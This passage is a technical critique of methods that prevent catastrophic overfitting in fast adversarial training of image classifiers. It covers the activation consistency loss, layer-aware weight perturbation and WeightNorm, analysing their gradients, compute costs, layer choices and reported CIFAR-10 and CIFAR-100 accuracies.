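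The notation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, supports this reading. It uses δ₀ for the starting point of either method, and FGSM-MEP constructs δ₀ from the momentum of earlier perturbations. The later paper also describes the 2024 method as aligning the network's predictions on clean and adversarial examples. This is imprecise because the 2024 formula compares hidden activations and does not use the clean image.

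A stored start changes what the loss penalises. Under the published settings of FGSM-MEP, each image starts from its last crafted perturbation. Once a pixel's perturbation reaches the edge of the budget, clipping cancels any further step in the same direction, so the step u is zero at that pixel unless the gradient changes sign.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the budget is 0.1 and the stored start is already (0.1, −0.1). If the gradient has the same signs as before, the attack stays where it is and the penalty is zero, even with weights of 20 and −20. With a stored start, the penalty applies to the response to changes in the attack rather than to a full attack step, so a channel that responds to a pattern repeated in every epoch could escape it. Complete escape is probably rare in practice, because the weights keep changing and many gradient signs are likely to change with them.

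The 2026 paper applied the 2024 method to both FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP at 16/255, and training stayed stable in all three runs with each. The loss can evidently prevent catastrophic overfitting when the reference perturbation is truly random, although most of the 2024 results probably come from stored perturbations.

### Gradients through one branch or both

The weights θ affect both sets of activations. Write a for the activations at x + δ and b for those at x + δ₀. Differentiating the squared difference in full gives

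$$2\,(a-b)^{\top}\Big(\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial b}{\partial\theta}\Big)$$

Programmers often stop the gradient instead, which means treating the reference as a fixed target and so removing ∂b/∂θ. Read literally, the formula in the 2024 paper requires the full derivative, but the main text does not specify whether the code stops the gradient.

The choice has a visible effect even in the two-pixel example. The weights start at (20, −20), and we take one gradient step on the penalty with a learning rate of 0.001.

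| Method | Gradient | New weights | Activation at x + δ₀ | Activation at x + δ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | – | (20, −20) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Through both branches | (20, −20) | (19.98, −19.98) | 1.998 | 3.996 | 1.998 |
| Reference fixed | (240, 160) | (19.76, −20.16) | 1.796 | 3.792 | 1.996 |

With gradients through both branches, the image cancels and the update changes only the response to the attack's step. With a fixed reference, the gradient is proportional to x + δ, so the image dominates the update. Training lowers the activation at x + δ towards the old target, but the activation at x + δ₀ falls almost as far because the two inputs are so similar. The gap closes slightly faster than with gradients through both branches, but the channel's response to the image changes much more.

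The fixed reference is still usable despite this effect, because other images in the batch pull the weights in other directions, the classification loss counteracts harmful changes, and normalisation removes some shifts that all images share. But the effect could reduce clean accuracy, and it would weaken the argument that the hidden-activation loss only reduces the layer's response to the attack.

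### How much work the random reference saves

The stated reason for using x + δ₀ rather than x is speed. A rough count of operations, with one forward pass as one unit of work, shows how much computation this could save. A backward pass takes about two units if it computes gradients for both activations and weights, and about one if it only needs pixel gradients. An FGSM-RS step therefore takes about five units, two for the attack and three for the weight update.

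Using the clean input as the reference requires an extra forward pass, but only up to the layer whose activations are penalised. Zhao and colleagues apply their loss at point B. If B is at the end of the first of ResNet-18's four groups of layers, which is a guess from the lettering, reaching it takes about 27% of the multiplications in a full forward pass. The estimates below rely on this guess.

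| Reference | Gradient through the reference | Estimated extra work per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack's starting point, reused | no | almost none |
| Attack's starting point, reused | yes | 11% |
| Clean image, new pass | no | 6% |
| Clean image, new pass | yes | 17% |

Reusing the starting point saves about 6% of a training step in either case. This is useful, but whether gradients flow through the reference matters more. Reuse would save more at a later layer, because the clean image would need a longer pass, and at the last layer it would save a whole forward pass, or 20% of the step.

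The same saving is possible without randomness. Plain FGSM starts at the clean image, so the clean activations are already available. WeightNorm needs no reference activations because the image cancels at the first convolution.

### Memory and batch normalisation

If point B is where the lettering suggests, it has 64 channels of 32 × 32 activations, or 65,536 numbers per image. Keeping these for a batch of 128 images in 32-bit precision takes about 34 megabytes of memory, which is little for a modern graphics card.

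Sending gradients through the reference requires the intermediate results from every layer up to B, not just the final activations. Common software discards this part of the computation graph after the attack's backward pass by default. Storing it would take very roughly ten times as much memory as the final activations alone, around 340 megabytes for the same batch. Stopping at B saves proportionally less memory than computation because the early layers have the largest maps and hold more than half of the network's activations. The alternative is to run x + δ₀ through the early layers again, which avoids the extra memory but gives up the time that reuse was meant to save.

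The old graph would still be valid for the weight update because the weights do not change between steps 2 and 7. After the update it is out of date, so the program has to build a new graph for every batch.

FGSM-MEP stores a perturbation and a momentum term for every training image. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the perturbations and the momentum terms each take about 614 megabytes in 32-bit precision, or more than a gigabyte together. The activation consistency loss does not itself need this stored data, so training with it could avoid the storage by using a random start.

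Batch normalisation, which ResNets apply after each convolution, raises a subtler problem. It subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. It computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch during training, but at test time it uses running averages collected during training.

Suppose that a channel has the values 1 and 3 for two randomly perturbed images, and that the attack raises them to 5 and 7. Normalising each pair by its own mean and standard deviation gives −1 and 1 both times, so the activation difference is zero. Normalising the attacked pair by the random pair's mean and standard deviation instead gives 3 and 5, a difference of 4 for each image. If the two passes use separate batch statistics, the loss may therefore miss any effect that the attack has on all images equally. Such an effect could reappear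 at test time, when clean and attacked images share the same running averages.

Mixing the two modes would be worse. If the attack's pass used running averages and the weight update used batch statistics, the activations would differ even for identical inputs, and the penalty could not reach zero. Reused activations are a fair reference only if both passes normalise in the same mode. These points follow from how batch normalisation works, and the 2024 paper's main text does not discuss them.

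### Measured training times

Training times depend on the hardware, the number of epochs and the code, so they can only be compared within a paper. For example, Wong and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with FGSM-RS at 2/255 in 12 hours, while Jia and colleagues report 44.5 hours for the same method. The times below are for CIFAR-10, and each ratio compares a method with the first row from the same paper.

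| Paper | Training method | Time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | FGSM-MEP | 92 min | 1.00 |
| | With the activation consistency loss | 93 min | 1.01 |
| | ConvergeSmooth | 104 min | 1.13 |
| Jia and colleagues | FGSM-RS | 51 min | 1.00 |
| | FGSM-RS with the output penalty | 73 min | 1.43 |
| | GradAlign | 178 min | 3.49 |
| | PGD training | 265 min | 5.20 |
| Li and colleagues | FGSM | 40 s per epoch | 1.00 |
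| | WeightNorm | 42 s per epoch | 1.05 |
| | GradAlign | 56 s per epoch | 1.40 |
| | GradNorm | 109 s per epoch | 2.73 |
| Xie and colleagues | FGSM | 119 min | 1.00 |
| | FGSM-RS | 124 min | 1.04 |
| | FGSMPR | 212 min | 1.78 |
| | GradAlign | 486 min | 4.08 |
| | PGD-7 | 493 min | 4.14 |

ConvergeSmooth, a 2023 method from the same four researchers as the activation consistency loss, constrains training images whose loss converges at an unusual rate. Training with the activation consistency loss took 11 minutes less than with ConvergeSmooth on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It took 93 minutes for every value of α₃, as expected, since only a multiplier changes.

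The one-minute gap to FGSM-MEP may understate the training time that the activation loss adds, depending on what the baseline run included. The published version of FGSM-MEP already has an output penalty, which raised training time from 51 to 73 minutes in Jia and colleagues' ablation, with either a random or a stored starting perturbation. If the 92-minute baseline run included this penalty, it was already computing a second branch, so the extra minute doesn't measure how much time the activation loss would add to bare single-step training.

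Judging by the operation count, Jia and colleagues' code probably sends gradients through both branches of the output penalty. With reused outputs, this should add a full backward pass, or 40% to the computation in a step. They measured increases of 43% on CIFAR-10 and, comparing FGSM-RS with their own methods, 35% on Tiny ImageNet and 43% on ImageNet. Stopping the gradient through one branch would have added at most 20%, for a repeated forward pass. Zhao and colleagues followed the same method for their baseline, so their code may also send gradients through both branches.

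For the activation loss itself, the count allows several readings of the 93 minutes:

- If the 92-minute baseline had no output penalty, an increase of 1% fits reused activations with the gradient stopped. Gradients through both branches should have added about ten minutes.
- If the baseline had the output penalty and the activation loss replaced it, training should have become faster, at around 73 minutes, because the second branch would end at point B.
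- If both penalties ran together, one extra minute is about right.

Measured training times vary too much for a one-minute difference between methods to mean much. Jia and colleagues needed 51 minutes for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 but 70 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of training images, all of the same size. Their own method took 43% longer than FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 but only 19% longer on CIFAR-100. The measurements do support the conclusion that training with the activation loss takes no longer than training with an output penalty, and far less time than PGD training.

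WeightNorm appears to be faster than gradient penalties, but the size of its advantage is less clear. GradAlign took 1.4 times as long as FGSM in Li and colleagues' paper and about four times as long in another. The lower figure is hard to explain. Li and colleagues attribute GradNorm's 109 seconds to second-order backpropagation, but GradAlign also needs second derivatives and took only 56 seconds. If their version of GradAlign skipped part of that computation, WeightNorm's advantage over the original GradAlign would be larger than the 25% they report.

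FGSMPR runs a PGD attack on a single image in each batch. With a typical batch of 128, this adds at most a few per cent to the arithmetic, yet training took 78% longer. A graphics card processes a batch in parallel, so one image takes much more than 1/128 of the time for 128 images. Judging by the extra time, each of the four additional passes probably took around 40% as long as a pass over a full batch. A penalty that reuses an existing pass over the whole batch avoids this overhead. The overhead was smaller on MNIST, where training took 627 seconds with FGSMPR, 481 with FGSM and 3,652 with PGD-40.

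Penalties that act only on the weights take even less computation, because they need neither a reference image nor extra activations. The 2026 paper proposes one that suppresses unusually large weights in each convolutional layer. In a test without adversarial training, 60 epochs took 15.5 minutes with this penalty and 15.4 without it.

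## Which layer to constrain, and how strongly

The activation consistency loss has two settings: the layer whose activations it compares and the penalty weight α₃. Zhao and colleagues varied both, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss at each of their five measurement points and with each of four penalty weights. They trained at a perturbation budget of 12/255 and tested at 16/255. The percentages below are accuracies under PGD-50.

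| Point | α₃ = 100 | α₃ = 200 | α₃ = 400 | α₃ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.90%, collapse | 24.35%, collapse | no learning | no learning |
| B | 24.18%, collapse | 29.65%, stable | 29.76%, stable | 29.73%, stable |
| C | 24.43%, collapse | 25.69%, collapse | 24.30%, collapse | 23.25%, collapse |
| D | 26.15%, collapse | 25.30%, collapse | 22.93%, collapse | 24.12%, collapse |
| E | 24.03%, collapse | 25.68%, collapse | 26.48%, collapse | no learning |

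Only constraining point B prevented the collapse, and only when α₃ was at least 200. The three networks that learned nothing scored exactly 10% on clean images and under every attack, the score a network gets if it assigns every image the same label out of ten. A network can crudely satisfy a penalty on activation differences by making all its activations equal.

### Where the five points are

ResNet-18 has an initial convolution followed by four groups of four convolutions, not counting the small ones on its shortcut connections. The natural places to measure activations are after the first convolution and at the end of each group. The letters A to E probably mark these five places in order, though this is an inference from their number and from each following a ReLU.

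| Place in ResNet-18 | Convolutions so far | Activations per image | Probable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 1 | 65,536 | A |
| End of group 1 | 5 | 65,536 | B |
| End of group 2 | 9 | 32,768 | C |
| End of group 3 | 13 | 16,384 | D |
| End of group 4 | 17 | 8,192 | E |

### Why collapsed networks still score 23 to 26%

A collapsed network should have almost no accuracy under PGD-50. In the same paper, networks that collapsed during FGSM-RS training scored between 0.14% and 2.66%. Scores in the layer experiment are higher, probably because it reports each network's best checkpoint, saved before the collapse.

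The paper's main text does not specify the checkpoint, but the clean accuracies also suggest that it was the best one rather than the final one. Collapse raises clean accuracy, and a network elsewhere in the paper that had collapsed at 12/255 reached 89.81%, while the 14 collapsed networks here have only 45 to 65%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* lists both checkpoints for FGSM-MEP runs that collapsed at 16/255, and the best one resembles these networks much more than the final one does.

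| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs in the layer experiment | 45–65% | 30–40% | 23–26% | 16–20% |
| FGSM-MEP, best checkpoint | 59.01% | 35.69% | 20.10% | 12.39% |
| FGSM-MEP, final checkpoint | 82.37% | 71.19% | 3.12% | 0.00% |

Zhao and colleagues also mention stopping training early when two competing methods collapsed in another comparison, so reporting a checkpoint from before the collapse would be consistent with their practice.

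If this is right, point B helps more than the table shows, and its lead of three to seven points under PGD-50 would be nearer 30 at the end of training. For someone who stops early anyway, the lead is smaller than it looks. Under AutoAttack with α₃ = 400, the network with the loss at point E scored 19.94% and the one with the loss at point B scored 19.85%. Point B's advantage in that comparison is clean accuracy, 72.62% against 55.20%.

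It would also mean that the accuracies of the failed runs mostly reflect how far training had got before the collapse, so comparing them wouldn't show whether a penalty delayed the collapse by ten epochs or did nothing.

### Is point B the most sensitive?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to point B being more sensitive to the collapse, citing their curves of the activation difference V. This explanation has several problems. V sums changes over a whole layer without dividing by the layer's size, so larger layers have larger values. If the locations above are correct, V would be 2.8 times as large at B as at E for the same average change per activation. The curves also jump at A and C, where the penalty failed at every weight. Point B was presumably just as sensitive at α₃ = 100, yet the network still collapsed.

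The number of layers constrained seems a better explanation. A penalty at one point constrains the layers before it but not the later ones. At A it would constrain one convolution, and the other 16 could still learn to amplify any trace of the attack that gets through. At B it would constrain five convolutions. Penalties at C, D and E also cover those five, but by then the attack's signal has mixed with image features, and the network may be able to carry it in changes too small or too diffuse for a mean square to detect. Measuring V at B while penalising A would be a simple test of this.

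Other points might also work at weights the experiment did not test. At B, doubling α₃ from 100 to 200 turned a collapse into a stable run. At A, the network collapsed at 200 and learned nothing at 400, and no weight in that twofold gap was tested. The untested gap at E, from 400 to 1000, is wider still. Points C and D might need more than 1000, although clean accuracy at D had already dropped from 63.89% to 44.86% over the range tested. The same α₃ also does not constrain every layer equally, because doubling a layer's activations quadruples its penalty. With one result per setting, the finding that only B works applies to the four weights tested and may not hold at others.

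### A threshold for the penalty weight

Zhao and colleagues call their loss insensitive to its penalty weight, which is fair at point B for weights from 200 to 1000. Across the four weights they tried in that range, including 300, accuracy under PGD-50 stayed between 29.36% and 29.76%. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 19.58% to 20.97%, with the highest figure at 1000, and clean accuracy fell from 74.08% to 71.30%. On CIFAR-100, even a weight of 100 was enough, and PGD-50 accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point over a tenfold range of weights.

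But the failure at 100 on CIFAR-10 contradicts the general claim. The loss was probably close to zero there too, until the network collapsed.

A threshold is what one would expect from a simple trade-off. Suppose that by relying on the attack's signal the network can lower its classification loss by G, and that this requires activation differences with a mean square of at least m. Collapsing then lowers the total loss only if

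$$\alpha_3 \cdot m < G$$

If G were 1, collapse would lower the total loss at α₃ = 100 for any m below 0.01, but at α₃ = 200 only for m below 0.005. Once α₃ is high enough that collapse no longer lowers the loss, raising it further should change little, which matches the flat results above 200. G and m presumably depend on the dataset, the budget and the layer, so 200 is not a universal threshold. At point B, it is safer to set α₃ too high than too low, because raising it from 200 to 1000 reduced clean accuracy by less than three points, while too low a value lets the network collapse.

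### Distortion layer by layer

Lin and colleagues compared layers by perturbing their weights. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS at 16/255 and examined it at peak robustness, at the onset of the collapse and afterwards. At each stage they added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. They tested layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, which match the five locations in the table above.

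At peak robustness, noise in the early layers changed the loss less than noise in the late layers. When catastrophic overfitting began, the early layers became sensitive first, while the sensitivity of the late layers barely changed. By the end, the early layers were the most sensitive.

Layers are hard to compare this way because they differ greatly in size and a disturbance in layer 1 passes through every later layer. These problems are less likely to account for the reversal over time. Lin and colleagues also computed the singular values of each layer's filters, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different input patterns. These values were fairly even before the collapse. Afterwards, the largest had grown in every layer examined and nearly tripled in the early layers. This supports the noise test, since singular values depend only on a layer's own weights. *ZeroGrad* (2021)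 had already reported that the weights of three convolution kernels jumped in the epoch of the collapse.

Lin and colleagues then removed weights from a collapsed network. Removing the largest 10% of weights in layers 1 to 5 reduced accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing small weights from the same layers had almost no effect, and removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had a smaller effect than removing them from the early layers. They conclude that large weights in the early layers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust.

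The location is convincing, but the recovery is slight. A network that gives every image the same label gets 10% under any attack, so 2.65% is hardly robustness, although the figure improved as they removed more large weights. The collapsed network also classified only 26% of FGSM examples correctly to begin with, which is far from the near-perfect defence that they attribute to the shortcuts. (The test attack may have differed from the randomly started one used in training.)

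### Layer-aware weight perturbation

Their remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), disturbs the weights during training so that the network cannot come to depend on a few of them. The backward pass that yields the FGSM perturbation δ also provides the gradient for the weights. LAP moves each layer's weights w_l a short way in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\nu_l = \lambda_l\,\frac{\nabla_{w_l}L}{\|\nabla_{w_l}L\|}\,\|w_l\|, \qquad \lambda_l = \beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

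Here l is the layer's number, L in the second formula is the number of layers, β sets the overall strength and γ is 0.3. The network then trains on x + δ with the disturbed weights. Unlike earlier weight-perturbation methods, LAP keeps the disturbance after the update, so disturbances accumulate from step to step.

For 17 layers, the formula gives the first layer the full strength β, the second 35% of it, the fifth 16% and the last 0.6%. A γ close to zero would disturb only the first layer, and a very large one would disturb all layers equally. Lin and colleagues tested both extremes and found that disturbing only the first layer failed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, while disturbing all layers equally greatly reduced clean accuracy.

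The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, averaged over three seeds. Training and testing use the same budget. N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues, draws noise of up to twice that budget.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS with LAP | 43.14% | 26.04% | 15.69% | 8.04% |
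| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 30.25% | 18.58% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM with LAP | 44.97% | 30.60% | 19.55% | 8.85% |
| GradAlign | 44.76% | 29.88% | 19.07% | 6.71% |
| PGD-10 | 46.37% | 33.13% | 21.98% | 10.88% |

LAP prevented catastrophic overfitting in FGSM-RS at 12/255 and 16/255, but left it three to four points behind GradAlign. Adding LAP to N-FGSM, which was already stable up to 16/255, improved it by less than a point. The results at 32/255 mean little, since always predicting the same class would score 10%. LAP's main advantage over GradAlign is speed. An epoch took 11.8 seconds with LAP, compared with 11.0 for FGSM and 36.1 for GradAlign.

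Variants tested at 16/255 show which parts of the method matter. Undoing the perturbation after each update, as in the original form of weight perturbation, gave 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Keeping the perturbation but dropping the layer-dependent strengths gave 12.53%, with clean accuracy of only 30.00%. Random perturbations with the layer-dependent strengths reached 11.22% and also prevented the collapse, so perturbing the weights at random seems to be enough to prevent it, and choosing the worst direction adds a few points of robust accuracy.

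The theoretical support is weaker. Lin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected error that includes a sum of 1/(2λ_l²) over the layers. With their settings at 16/255 and 50,000 training images, the last layer's term alone pushes the bound above 40, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

LAP also appears to need more tuning than the activation consistency loss. For FGSM-RS, β rises from 0.002 at 8/255 to 0.05 at 16/255, whereas Zhao and colleagues used α₃ = 200 at both 12/255 and 16/255. The two methods are similarly robust when both start from FGSM-RS. At 16/255, the 2024 loss has a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.82% and a clean accuracy of 73.82% in the 2026 paper, compared with 15.69% and 64.83% for LAP. The networks and training schedules differ, so the nine-point gap in clean accuracy is only suggestive.

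### The first layer

Both groups' results point to the early part of the network, as do those of Park and Lee, whose hidden perturbations worked in the first two layer groups and failed in the last two. Results for the first layer alone are mixed. Penalising activations at point A failed, and so did LAP when it perturbed only layer 1, but WeightNorm, which constrains only the first layer's filters, prevented the collapse at 8/255 in Li and colleagues' experiments.

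The smaller budget may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because WeightNorm also kept training stable at 16/255. How the two penalties treat small responses may also matter. WeightNorm adds up absolute values, so its pull on a filter's response stays equally strong however small the response becomes, whereas the pull of a squared penalty weakens as the difference shrinks. Under the squared penalty, a faint trace of the attack could therefore pass through point A while adding little to the penalty, and later layers could amplify it.

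Normalisation may matter too. WeightNorm acts on the raw output of the filters, whereas point A, if the location is right, comes after batch normalisation and a ReLU. Because normalisation rescales each channel, shrinking a filter does not reduce the penalty at A. The network has to change the filter's shape or lower the channel's learned scale, and lowering the scale weakens image and attack alike. Later layers can reverse a modest reduction in scale, so at α₃ = 100 or 200 the network could lower the penalty without weakening the attack relative to the image. An extreme reduction would leave no signal to classify, as seems to have happened at 400. The network could do the same at point B, however, so this hypothesis is not sufficient without the coverage argument.

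The reference image also differs, since only the 2024 loss uses the attack's starting point. Pan argues that a consistency penalty on logits becomes self-referential when it uses that starting point, because it rewards the network for flattening exactly the direction the attack follows. He reports that this destroyed robustness in his experiments. Something similar could happen at A, but the loss at B and Jia and colleagues' output penalty both use the same reference and work, so the reference is at most a contributing factor.

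Finally, the experiments differ in training method and architecture as well as in their penalties. Li and colleagues used plain FGSM on a PreActResNet-18, and Zhao and colleagues used FGSM-MEP on a ResNet-18. Training the ResNet-18 with FGSM-MEP and penalising absolute instead of squared differences at A, before and after normalisation, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

### Other architectures

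Zhao and colleagues kept α₃ at 200 for other networks, but they give no rule for finding the equivalent of point B in a network with a different layout. V also jumped at A and C, so a jump in V would not be enough to identify the right layer. Repeating their full search would take 20 runs of 93 minutes, or 31 hours. Based on Jia and colleagues' timings, that is about as much computation as five or six PGD training runs, so anyone training a single network would lose the savings.

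Width also matters, because the loss averages over channels. At α₃ = 200, a change of 1 throughout a single channel adds 3.1 to the loss in a layer of 64 channels but 1.25 in the first group of a WideResNet-28-10, which has 160 channels. Adding the same 3.1 there would take α₃ = 500. A wide range of weights works at B, so this adjustment may be unnecessary, but the difference is a reason to start with a higher α₃ in wide networks.

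LAP doesn't require choosing a layer, because its formula uses only the layer's number, but the overall strength, β, still depends on the architecture. For FGSM-RS at 8/255, Lin and colleagues raised β from 0.002 on PreActResNet-18 to 0.024 on WideResNet-34. For plain FGSM, they used 0.003 on a small vision transformer, a tenth of the value they used on PreActResNet-18.

Transformers may not need a constraint at moderate budgets. In Lin and colleagues' tests, plain FGSM training of the small transformer stayed stable at 8/255 and 12/255 but collapsed at 16/255. Li and colleagues trained a compact vision transformer with plain FGSM at 16/255, and it did not collapse. They suspected that non-overlapping patches were responsible. Moving a convolutional network's first filters two or three pixels at a time also made its training more stable. This again suggests that the start of the network matters,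 but it doesn't show which transformer layer would correspond to point B.

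## Results across datasets, architectures and budgets

The layer experiment used one network, one dataset and one training budget. Zhao and colleagues report that the setting it led to, a penalty weight of 200 at point B, also prevents the collapse on other datasets and networks. However, the accuracies in their main text all come from ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with training budgets from 10/255 to 16/255 and on CIFAR-100 at 12/255. For other networks and datasets, they refer readers to a supplement.

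The test budget is 16/255 throughout, whatever the training budget, so the main text reports no accuracy for the loss at 8/255, the budget most other work uses. Zhao and colleagues chose 16/255 to allow for attackers who exceed the budget the defender trained for. They went no higher because larger changes might alter what a person sees in the image.

### The comparison with ConvergeSmooth

| Dataset | Training budget | Method | Clean | PGD-50 | C&W | AutoAttack |
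|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | FGSM-MEP | 74.71% | 35.52% | 33.05% | 27.23% |
| | | ConvergeSmooth | 71.79% | 27.95% | 24.12% | 19.11% |
| | | Activation consistency loss | 74.08% | 29.65% | 25.32% | 19.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | FGSM-MEP | 53.32% | 26.56% | 22.10% | 18.98% |
| | | ConvergeSmooth | 63.84% | 32.95% | 28.19% | 23.68% |
| | | Activation consistency loss | 65.01% | 34.17% | 29.79% | 22.85% |
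| CIFAR-100 | 12/255 | ConvergeSmooth | 50.61% | 14.70% | 12.54% | 9.04% |
| | | Activation consistency loss | 51.01% | 14.86% | 13.06% | 10.08% |

The main competing method is Zhao and colleagues' own ConvergeSmooth from 2023, which selects training images with unusual loss convergence and adds a smoothing constraint for them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* describes the method as highly sensitive to biases in that selection. The activation consistency loss does not select images, and Zhao and colleagues present easier tuning as one of its advantages.

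The method's advantage in accuracy is small. On CIFAR-10 at 12/255, it leads ConvergeSmooth by 2.3 points on clean images and 0.6 under AutoAttack. At 16/255, it leads by 1.2 points both on clean images and under PGD-50, but trails by 0.8 under AutoAttack, which is the more reliable test. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 0.4 points on clean images and 1.0 under AutoAttack.

Zhao and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread over seeds, and the main text does not specify which checkpoint they tested. When Pan and Yao trained FGSM-MEP with ConvergeSmooth three times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.81 points. If single runs vary that much at larger budgets too, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is larger than either AutoAttack gap on CIFAR-10. The two methods are therefore best treated as tied on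 robustness, with a modest lead for the activation loss on clean images.

The training budget affects accuracy much more than the choice between these two methods. When Zhao and colleagues trained with the activation loss at 16/255 instead of 12/255, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 3.1 points and clean accuracy fell by 9.1.

They also compared four methods on CIFAR-10 with random noise of up to 16/255 added to every test image. ATAS is the method from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, and ZeroGrad ignores pixels whose gradients are close to zero. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

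| Training budget | ATAS | ZeroGrad | ConvergeSmooth | Activation consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 10.94% | 10.97% | 18.23% | 20.07% |
| 12/255 | 11.91% | 12.85% | 19.11% | 22.08% |
| 14/255 | 13.38% | 15.64% | 22.51% | 23.54% |
| 16/255 | 16.95% | 15.15% | 25.10% | 27.37% |

With test-time noise, the activation loss scores highest at every budget, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison without noise. Test-time noise can hide gradients from an attacker, and it seems to have helped some methods more than others. At 16/255, it raised the activation loss's score by 4.5 points and ConvergeSmooth's by 1.4, which moved the activation loss ahead of ConvergeSmooth.

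The 12/255 row also seems to contain an error. ConvergeSmooth has the same clean, PGD-50, C&W and AutoAttack accuracies, to two decimal places, as in the test without noise. Four exact matches are hard to explain if noise was added to the images, so the three-point lead in that row is probably between a network tested with noise and one tested without it.

ATAS and ZeroGrad are further behind, by 8 to 12 points. Zhao and colleagues stopped training early for runs of these two methods that collapsed, so the gap partly reflects unfinished training. ATAS also kept much higher clean accuracy, 79.91% against 64.08% at 16/255, so it makes a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

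### The strange FGSM-MEP result at 12/255

The first row of the main table is hard to reconcile with the others. FGSM-MEP, the baseline to which Zhao and colleagues add their activation consistency loss, was supposed to collapse at this budget, but the table gives it 27.23% accuracy under AutoAttack. Taken at face value, the results show that adding the loss lowers this accuracy by 7.5 points.

The row cannot describe a fully collapsed network, but it may describe a checkpoint from before the collapse. That would fit the FGSM-MEP result at 16/255 (53.32% clean accuracy and 18.98% under AutoAttack), but it fits the 12/255 result badly. In the layer experiment, which used the same baseline and budgets, the networks apparently saved before a collapse reached 16 to 20% under AutoAttack and at most 65% on clean images. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ten-step PGD training reached only 21.98%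 under AutoAttack at 16/255, though with a different network and schedule.

A more likely explanation is that the row comes from a stable run tested at 12/255 by mistake. For another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two networks at 12/255, one with Jia and colleagues' output penalty and one without, and attacked both at 12/255 and 16/255. The network trained with the penalty was much more robust. An AutoAttack accuracy of 27% would be ordinary at a test budget of 12/255, where Lin and colleagues measured 26.04% for FGSM-RS with their weight perturbations and 29.88% for GradAlign.

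The table marks 74.08% in bold as the best clean accuracy at 12/255, although FGSM-MEP has 74.71%. Zhao and colleagues apparently did not count FGSM-MEP as a competitor, but the main text does not explain why.

If the row does come from the network with the output penalty, that penalty alone kept training stable at 12/255. The baseline would then collapse without the activation loss at this budget only because it omits a penalty that the published version of FGSM-MEP includes.

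### A retest at 16/255

The 2026 backdoor paper reports a more careful test, with three runs per method on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 16/255 for both training and testing. It gives results for both the final network and the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

| Method | Stable runs | Best checkpoint: clean, AutoAttack | Final network: clean, PGD-50, AutoAttack |
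|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 0 of 3 | 54.69%, 12.63% | 80.80%, 0.00%, 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS with the 2024 method | 3 of 3 | 73.32%, 16.21% | 73.82%, 22.00%, 15.82% |
| FGSM-MEP | 0 of 3 | 59.01%, 12.39% | 82.37%, 3.12%, 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP with the 2024 method | 3 of 3 | 64.45%, 22.45% | 64.20%, 31.88%, 22.40% |
| GradAlign | 0 of 3 | 58.17%, 17.02% | 70.86%, 0.00%, 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 3 of 3 | 74.16%, 12.07% | 75.60%, 16.76%, 10.87% |
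| NuAT | 3 of 3 | 74.62%, 18.43% | 75.29%, 23.44%, 18.06% |

All six runs without the 2024 method collapsed, and all six with it stayed stable. The clean and AutoAttack accuracies for FGSM-MEP are also less than a point below the original figures. This is good evidence that the loss prevents catastrophic overfitting in this setting.

Jia and colleagues' ablation left open whether an output penalty still works at larger budgets. The 2026 paper describes FGSM-MEP as including this penalty, and all three FGSM-MEP runs collapsed at 16/255. If the experiments did include the penalty, comparing outputs alone did not prevent collapse at this budget, but adding the comparison of hidden activations did.

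The retest is not an independent replication, because the two papers share three authors. The main text does not give the layer or the penalty weight used in the retest, and it describes the method imprecisely, which leaves some doubt about which loss the runs used. The GradAlign baseline was probably poorly tuned, since it collapsed in every run here but was stable at the same budget in experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion and by Lin and colleagues.

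The paper's table does not clearly support its claim that the 2024 method is the state of the art. NuAT uses a matrix norm to penalise differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. It beats FGSM-RS combined with the 2024 method by 2.2 points under AutoAttack and 1.5 points on clean images. FGSM-MEP combined with the 2024 method is more robust than NuAT, but its clean accuracy is 11 points lower.

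### Stability and robustness

At the end of training, the 2024 method improves FGSM-MEP by 22.4 points under AutoAttack. This compares a stable run with a collapsed one, so the gain combines preventing the collapse with any further improvement in robustness. Compared with FGSM-MEP's best checkpoint, the gain is 10 points.

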